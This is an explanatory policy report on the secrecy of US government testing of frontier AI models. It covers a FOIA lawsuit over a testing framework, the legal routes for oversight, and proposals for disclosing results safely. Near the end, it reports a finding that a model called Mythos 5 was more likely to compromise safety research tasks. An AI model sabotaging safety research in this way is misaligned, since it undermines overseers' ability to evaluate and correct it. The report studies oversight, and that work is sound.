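On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that opposes authoritarian government, sent records requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury Department, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse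 for software vulnerabilities that agencies set up under the same order.

The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to resend its request another way. The other two agencies did not answer. On 1 September the group filed *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 1:26-cv-03064, in the federal district court in Washington.

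The ordinary 20-day period would not have ended until 4 September, so the group relied mainly on the shorter deadline for expedited processing. It asked for the records by 30 September, when the law protecting companies that share cyber threat information with GOLD EAGLE was due to expire. It also argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks. Courts have accepted similar arguments about timing. The group's memorandum cites orders requiring agencies to quickly process records on warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings, and records on an impeachment before the proceedings ended. Such orders help a requester get an answer sooner, but they do not determine which records an agency may withhold.

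Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that the group "does not seek classified information". It asks for the rules and the names of participants but leaves out the classified benchmarks and the threshold. Even if the group won completely, the public would get no test results. The public would also learn nothing about nuclear risk, because the framework concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities.

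Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that officials could use secret rules to favor some companies over others. It offers no evidence that this has happened under the framework. The concern is hard to confirm or dismiss while the names of the companies that receive early access remain secret.

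In September the two sides reached an agreement. It appears to be the joint status report of 15 September, in which the group narrowed its request to four items:

- the framework's text
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" that may use a covered model before its wider release
- records showing the legal authority for both programs

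The group gave up its request for records of which developers had joined the framework or considered joining, expecting a quicker response in return. On 30 October the cyber director's office wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) described the accompanying index, which lists the reason for each withholding without revealing the record. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but the page counts and dates it gives are consistent.

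| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

### How strong the exemption claims are

The government's letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, only part of the document may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only if a senior official directs or takes part in the decision on that particular document. A judge could ask who classified the framework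 and when. The letter's wording is also odd, because "grave damage" is not the order's standard for either Secret or Top Secret.

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields threat information that companies give the government. Rules that officials wrote do not obviously fit that description, though they might include some information from companies.

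It is also doubtful that the final framework counts as internal deliberation. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that agencies cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold rules they have adopted. The administration had also shown a draft to private companies. But the letter separately claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts.

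The government has a better case for withholding the other records. A draft order that officials discussed before the President signed the final version is a typical internal document. According to the index, the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which courts usually treat as business secrets. The dates of the messages still show that officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules, since the first is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework.

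No court ruling or further release had been publicly reported by early December. Usually, the government next submits sworn statements supporting its claims and asks the judge to rule without a trial. The judge can also read the records in private, which would not take long for 60 pages. Judges generally defer to officials' predictions about harm to national security, but deference is harder to justify if the government has given inconsistent accounts of whether a document is classified.

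### What a request for nuclear findings would face

Suppose a journalist asked NNSA for its report on a particular commercial model. The parts containing Restricted Data would fall under Exemption 3, because the Atomic Energy Act requires them to be kept secret. The main legal question would be whether the material fits the Act's definition, and a court would probably accept the Energy Department's answer. Showing that an official had skipped a step in the classification order would not help the journalist, because the secrecy comes from the Act. The requirement to foresee a specific harm would not help either, because it does not apply to information that a statute bars from release.

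The review would also be slower. A trained reviewer would have to identify the Restricted Data, often without paragraph markings as a guide. NNSA would probably consult the NSA or CAISI if either had contributed to the test, and it would normally give the developer a chance to object before releasing business information. Another statute protects some unclassified information about nuclear facilities and their security.

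NNSA might even refuse to say whether the report exists. Courts allow this response when a yes or no would itself reveal protected information. Such a refusal would make little sense for Claude, because NNSA and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged their tests. It would be more plausible for a model whose developer had never mentioned NNSA, since confirming a test might reveal which companies cooperate.

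A request for basic facts about the program would be more likely to succeed. The journalist could ask for records showing how many models NNSA tested in a year, how much it spent and when it signed agreements with developers. These records would not necessarily reveal anything about weapon design. NNSA could still object that the records expose the limits of its testing, but it would have to explain why.

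### Audits by the Government Accountability Office

GAO can examine classified programs without making their contents public. Its auditors, who need clearances and access approvals for this work, have long reviewed NNSA's weapons programs. A committee could ask GAO whether the laboratories test enough models, use sound methods and send their findings to the right officials. GAO also accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member.

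Federal law gives GAO a right to information about an agency's activities and spending. If an agency refuses, the head of GAO can send a formal demand and eventually sue. But the President can block a suit over activities he has designated as foreign intelligence, and the White House can block some suits over internal deliberations. In 2002, GAO sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue.

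GAO would find it harder to audit the NSA than NNSA. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies must cooperate with GAO but generally may not give it information for reviews of core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis. Whether the NSA's AI tests are core intelligence work is debatable, as is whether they count as intelligence activities under the National Security Act.

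Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes EO 14409 for giving GAO no role, requiring no unclassified report to Congress and leaving no way to obtain information through FOIA. She is right that the order requires no report. But GAO's authority and FOIA both rest on statutes, so they apply even if an executive order doesn't mention them. GAO therefore keeps its usual powers, though it still faces its usual difficulties with intelligence agencies.

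### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and has a broad right to see its records. The Energy Department's inspector general covers NNSA, and the NSA and the Commerce Department have their own. Inspectors general can start work without a request from Congress.

Inspectors general can also warn committees quickly. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem with an agency's own programs or operations to the agency head, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The inspector general could use this procedure if NNSA had ignored an alarming test result, but a dangerous answer from a model would not be enough.

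The Defense Secretary can stop an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general to protect national security, but Congress must be notified, which at least alerts the committees to a possible problem. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law but did not order the government to reinstate those who sued.

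### Protected disclosures by employees

An employee who knows that officials are hiding a finding can sometimes lawfully take it to Congress. A 1999 law, 42 U.S.C. § 7239, protects people who do this if they work on the Energy Department's defense activities, including contractors' employees, who make up most of the staff at the weapons laboratories. They can give classified evidence to a member of a committee that oversees the department, to cleared committee staff or to the inspector general, but they must follow the department's rules for protecting the information.

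The law protects a disclosure only if the evidence shows a type of wrongdoing or danger that the law lists, such as a violation of law, a false statement to Congress or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If the Energy Secretary told a committee that no model had given useful help with a weapon, and a laboratory scientist had a test report showing otherwise, the scientist could show the report to a member of that committee. A scientist who only thought that the department should publish more would have no protection.

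NSA employees follow a different procedure under a 1998 law. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it past the deadline after the Justice Department advised that the law did not cover it. Congress received the complaint after public pressure, mainly because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

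None of these laws protects an employee who gives a classified finding to a reporter. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian election hacking.

### Release by a vote of Congress

House Rule X and Senate Resolution 400 set out how the House and Senate Intelligence Committees can make classified information public. A committee first votes that release would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the committee notifies the President, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the President objects, the committee cannot release the information on its own, but the full chamber can vote to do so after debating the question in closed session.

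Neither chamber is known to have used these rules to publish something over a President's objection. Two disputes from before the rules existed had different outcomes. In November 1975, a Senate committee released its report on assassination plots against foreign leaders although President Ford opposed it. Two months later, the House voted 246 to 124 not to publish a House committee's report on the intelligence agencies until the President had cleared it. Someone leaked that report to the press.

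In January 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted under the House rule to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump agreed, and the memo came out four days later. He initially objected to a Democratic reply, which the committee published with redactions three weeks after the first memo. A committee is therefore most likely to get material released quickly when its majority and the President both want it released.

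More often, committees negotiate. In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 11 to 3 to seek declassification of the summary of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program. It argued with the White House and the CIA over redactions for eight months before publishing the summary in December.

These procedures cover information that the Intelligence Committees hold, so an NNSA finding sent only to the Armed Services Committees would have to reach the Intelligence Committees first. Members could vote to release a single sentence, such as a statement that a named model gave substantial help with a nuclear weapon. This would warn the public while keeping the model's answer secret, but a President could still object that terrorists would learn from it which model to use.

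## Proposals for publishing more without spreading weapons knowledge

Weapons builders can learn which model to use from a public warning that names it. Proposals for more openness are meant to warn the public without giving weapons builders this help, which is easier for some kinds of information than for others.

### The case for secrecy

A small group that wants a nuclear weapon can get answers from any number of AI models, but it has trouble telling good answers from bad ones because it has no weapons designers. If NNSA announced which one of 30 models gave correct and useful answers, the group would get the expert judgment it lacks and could ignore the other 29. A country with its own weapons scientists would gain less from knowing the model's name, but detailed scores could show it which topics American designers consider important.

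Even total scores can reveal correct answers. Suppose an outsider knows the questions on a ten-question test and finds that two models give the same answer to every question except the fourth. If the government publishes a score of six for the first model and seven for the second, the outsider knows that the second model got question four right. Each additional score allows more comparisons like this. Keeping the questions secret prevents most of them, but the government then has to guard the questions for as long as it uses the test.

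Publication can also spoil a test. The questions could leak, and a developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model could tune its model to score just below it.

The government has another reason to keep the results of cyber tests secret. A column in Semafor in August 2026 argued that the real value of early access is a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which a government would want to keep private. If the NSA learns that a new model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw, it can fix that flaw in its own systems before an adversary looks for it.

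Finally, an agency can release a finding next year if secrecy turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot take back one it has published. This matters most for nuclear findings, because information about weapon design stays useful for decades. But delaying publication can also do permanent harm if a dangerous model stays on sale because nobody outside the agency knew enough to press for a fix.

### The case for disclosure

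Fewer people can catch a mistake in a classified test, because only those with clearance can read its method. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Outside scientists could spot that weakness if the method were published.

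In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticized EO 14409 for giving the NSA's director a role in setting the cyber standard and the final say on which models meet it. If the director wrongly designates a model, its developer may delay a harmless product. If the director misses a dangerous model, it may go on sale without the precautions it needs.

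Others share Protect Democracy's worry about favoritism, though nobody has shown that it has occurred. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organizations with early access to frontier models and found no published criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can fix its software before its competitors know what to fix. Hickok objected that the order lets an intelligence agency help decide who gets this advantage. Critics of CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House told the Associated Press that officials could mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the President might bring the center more money.

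Secrecy also leaves people arguing about policy from claims they can't test. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos is one example. Another is the export control order that, according to De Mooy, took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days. Customers lost access without seeing the evidence against the company.

The Semafor column compared AI tests with drug approvals and car safety tests, which governments don't keep secret. The comparison supports publishing procedures, but it is weaker for results, because AI test results, unlike crash test results, could help someone build a weapon. The column also suggested that the government may have little to hide because the science of AI testing is so new. If so, secrecy mainly hides how weak the tests are, which Congress needs to know before relying on them.

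### Nuclear details and procedures

The arguments for secrecy apply to some parts of a test much more than others.

| Information | Help to a weapons builder | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear questions, answers and grades | Direct | Leaked questions spoil the test |
| A named model's scores by topic | Shows when to trust the model | Developer's business interests |
| Name of a model with an alarming result | Useful if the builder can get the model | Developer's business interests |
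| Broad outcome for a group of unnamed models | Very little | Readers might guess the names |
| Exact cyber threshold | Little | Developers could aim just below it |
| Number, dates and length of reviews | None | Might show which companies take part |
| Rules for early access, and the legal authority for them | None | None related to weapons |

The law treats most of the first row as Restricted Data, and none of the proposals discussed here would make it public. The case for disclosure is strongest for the last row, but The Information reported that the administration withheld the framework's text even after an agreement in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

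De Mooy pointed out that the United States has for decades published technical thresholds for its export controls, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies know when the rules apply. Officials kept their assessment methods classified. She proposed a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. A developer could get around a computing threshold by improving a model after its main training run, so she would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine.

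The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for "trusted partners." An applicant would have to show what critical service it protects, keep the model secure and log its use. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about weapons. The federation estimated the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year.

### Dated unclassified summaries

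A dated summary would state when the tests took place, which model versions the testers used and when the next summary is due. Without dates, a reader in November could mistake a finding about a model from March for one about the current model. De Mooy asked for yearly public statistics on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes, along with unclassified summaries for Congress. The Foushee amendment would require a public summary of a report on the military's own AI.

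The agency that ran the tests would normally write the summary, and its classification office would decide what to cut. Both may have an interest in how the summary reads. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons programs, drawn from a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the original's caveats and so misrepresented what analysts believed. An inspector general, or the committees that hold the classified version, could reduce the risk of a misleading summary by stating publicly whether it is fair.

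An unclassified summary of nuclear weapons research can still be useful. In 2006 JASON, a group of cleared scientists, reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how the plutonium cores of US warheads age. NNSA released an unclassified summary of the group's conclusion that most types would last at least 100 years, much longer than earlier official estimates. Congress could use that figure when deciding whether to pay for new cores, and the summary did not explain how to make them.

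### One nuclear finding at three levels of detail

The following summaries describe an invented set of tests.

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| General | "During 2027, NNSA tested advanced AI models for nuclear weapons risk and worked with developers to address its findings." |
| Intermediate | "From January to June 2027, NNSA tested six models from four developers. With safeguards removed, one model gave substantial help to people without weapons training. With safeguards on, it still gave limited help. The developer strengthened the safeguards, and NNSA retested the model on 10 June." |
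| Detailed | "Model X answered 41 of 50 questions correctly, including 10 of 10 on topic A and 3 of 10 on topic B." |

The general text would be true whether all six models had given dangerous help or none had. A weapons builder could learn from the detailed text which model to use, and that it is reliable on topic A but not on topic B.

The intermediate version seems the best of the three. A member who read it could ask how NNSA defines "substantial" and why the original safeguards failed. It also separates what the model can do from what an ordinary user can get it to do.

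Readers might still work out which model the finding describes. If only one of the four developers announced new nuclear safeguards in early June, readers could make a good guess. Running totals could also identify a model. Suppose NNSA reported in December that it had now tested seven models and that two had given substantial help. If only one suitable model had come out since June, readers would know which one it was. NNSA could avoid this by reporting on a new group of models each time and by waiting to publish until the developer had fixed the problem.

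Delaying publication would not help with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Naming an open-weight model would also help a weapons builder more than naming a closed one, since anyone could download it. NNSA might do better to warn the committees and the agencies that watch for nuclear smuggling, and leave the model out of the public summary.

### Publishing that a test took place and its broad outcome

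Customers would learn more from a one- or two-word result for each model tested, listed by name, than from a summary of a group. De Mooy suggested five possible outcomes for a cyber review: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal authority. The reviewing agency would choose one and explain its choice in writing, and the public would get prompt notice of any restriction. She also described a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

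The agency would have to publish outcomes for every model on the same schedule. If it announced only the good ones, people would take its silence about a model as a sign of a bad result. For nuclear tests, it would be safer to publish only that a test took place and report the outcome in a summary covering several models, because even "proceed with conditions" could suggest that a model knows something useful.

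De Mooy would let companies advertise that a model had completed the review, which would give them a reason to take part. Buyers might take "completed" to mean "safe", so companies that advertise this should specify that the review covered only cyber risk.

Officials have sometimes objected to publishing even less than this. The White House had CAISI take down its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. Knowing the names of the three companies in the announcement would not help anyone build a weapon.

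### Publishing methods but not questions

An agency could describe how it tested a model without publishing the questions. It could state how many questions it asked, how many times it asked each one, who graded the answers, whether safeguards were on, and how well people did without the model. Scale AI released much of this information about its chemistry benchmark, FedScoop reported.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, publishes the scale that experts in biological and chemical defense used to rate the model's help. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0. Publishing these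 details lets readers see that the chemists disagreed, which an average would have hidden.

NNSA could publish a scale like this one without revealing anything about weapon design. The testing agency would decide how much to describe, and the developer might ask it to leave out details of the model's safeguards. Some risk would remain, because a description of a test also shows its limits. If testers reported spending 20 hours trying to get past a model's refusals, an attacker would know that they had not tested whether 40 hours would work. The agency could make the figure less useful to attackers by giving a range.

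### Cleared outside assessors

Cleared assessors could check an evaluation without the public seeing any of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims, make methods more independent and add expertise. The forum, an industry body, says developers decide when to engage an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. The Associated Press noted that developers can also limit an assessor's access or stop using the assessor altogether.

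The Federation of American Scientists' plan would avoid that problem by using federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits that work mainly for the government. The plan lists four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. All four already do classified work for agencies involved in EO 14409. Their contracts limit outside work, so AI developers do not pay them.

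The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in EO 14409 write the classified cyber benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a center.
3. The center tests the model on isolated, secure computers and keeps full logs.
4. The center sends a classified report that gives one of three findings for each standard: "exceeds threshold," "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold."
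5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the federation gave what it called rough estimates of the plan's cost and staffing. The plan would need $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. CAISSI, by comparison, gets $10 million a year. The work would take 38 to 58 staff years annually, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to assign to such centers.

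It also conceded that another layer of review would take time, but did not estimate how much. The order gives the government at most 30 days with a model. If the assignment, the report and the director's decision took four days each, 18 days would remain for testing. A standing agreement could remove most of the delay from the assignment. The federation expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so if each took 30 days, an average of one to three would be under way at any time. The centers would need enough cleared staff to run them in parallel.

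A more basic objection is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds these centers, so the assessor would depend on the organization whose work it was checking. The federation acknowledged that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considered them a clear improvement on the current arrangement. That seems right, particularly because a written finding from someone else makes it harder for a director to ignore an inconvenient result. But the finding would be secret, and the plan does not require anyone to tell Congress when the director rejects it. A yearly public count of these disagreements would take little work and reveal nothing about any model.

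The federation's plan covers only cyber tests. NNSA's weapons laboratories are themselves federally funded research centers, so hiring one to test AI models for nuclear risk would add no independence. NNSA could instead have a second laboratory regrade the first one's results, or convene a panel like JASON. Each extra reviewer makes a leak a little more likely, so the group would have to be small.

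### What the UK institute and AI developers publish

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes far more. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update* (2024) reports tests of five models, identified only by color. Several of them did about as well as experts with doctorates on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results across many models, which could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024.

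The British institute has also released findings about named models. In 2024, it and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluation covered biological and cyber capabilities, so the US government has published the kind of result it now withholds. Developers include the British institute's findings in their own documents. Anthropic, for example, reported the institute's tests of Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. The institute is not known to have published a nuclear result.

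Developers disclose a great deal about biological and chemical risk. Anthropic stated in its September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but judged that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Readers cannot easily act on this information because Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, and Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards. This example seems to weaken the argument that officials must never name a model and describe its dangers, since they too could do so only when access to the model's dangerous abilities is controlled.

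The 2026 card contains much less about nuclear testing. Its table of contents lists sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. Anthropic was more explicit in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, where it explained that NNSA ran the nuclear tests and shared only high-level metrics and guidance, and that the results would stay private. OpenAI disclosed in its December 2024 card for o1 that it had tested nuclear knowledge without using classified information and that a full evaluation would require the Energy Department's help. The main nuclear result a developer has published is still the accuracy of the classifier in Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

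Publishing a result does not always let outsiders check it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers in Norway, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depended on Anthropic's internal tools or very large computing budgets. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. The researchers also criticized Anthropic for reporting a bad result under a reassuring headline. The British institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the researchers could criticize the headline only because Anthropic had published that figure.

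### Scholarship on secret oversight

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise agencies in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice a problem and complain. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which let them spend less time on matters that bother nobody and get credit for helping those who complain.

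Congress can't rely much on outside complaints to find problems with classified evaluations, because almost nobody except laboratory employees and developers can see them. Laboratory employees have some legal protection if they report a problem. A developer may complain about a harsh result but has no reason to report a lenient one. Congress therefore needs more routine checks here than elsewhere, such as annual reports and GAO audits. Publishing methods and outcomes would let outsiders catch some problems, though people who see only part of a test will sometimes raise false alarms.

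Amy Zegart explained in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) why members of Congress do little routine oversight of intelligence agencies. Voters rarely reward the work, few interest groups press for it, and members cannot talk about much of what they learn. Term limits on the House Intelligence Committee also make it harder to build expertise. AI may be a partial exception, because voters are worried about it and well-funded companies and advocacy groups lobby Congress on it. But the companies have their own interests, and a member who spends months on a secret NNSA report still has nothing to show constituents. An unclassified summary would give that member something to discuss in public.

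*The Double Black Box* (Ashley Deeks, 2025) extends this problem to AI. National security agencies already work in secret, and even their own experts may be unable to explain how an AI system reached a result, so Congress has trouble judging whether an agency acted lawfully and competently. The book is mainly about AI that the government uses. Testing a commercial model is different because a good test makes the model easier to understand, but the public still cannot see what the testers learned.

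In a 2023 article for Lawfare, Deeks considered regulating high-risk national security AI the way Congress regulates covert action, which requires the President's approval and notice to Congress. Such notice would be useful when a test result is alarming, but less useful if the President could limit it to the Gang of Eight.

*Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) suggested that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can check the executive branch when the public cannot. AI developers and the British institute could play that role for cyber and biological tests, because they can examine the same models and publish their own findings. They could do much less about nuclear tests, because most developers lack the clearances and Britain receives American nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement that restricts passing it on.
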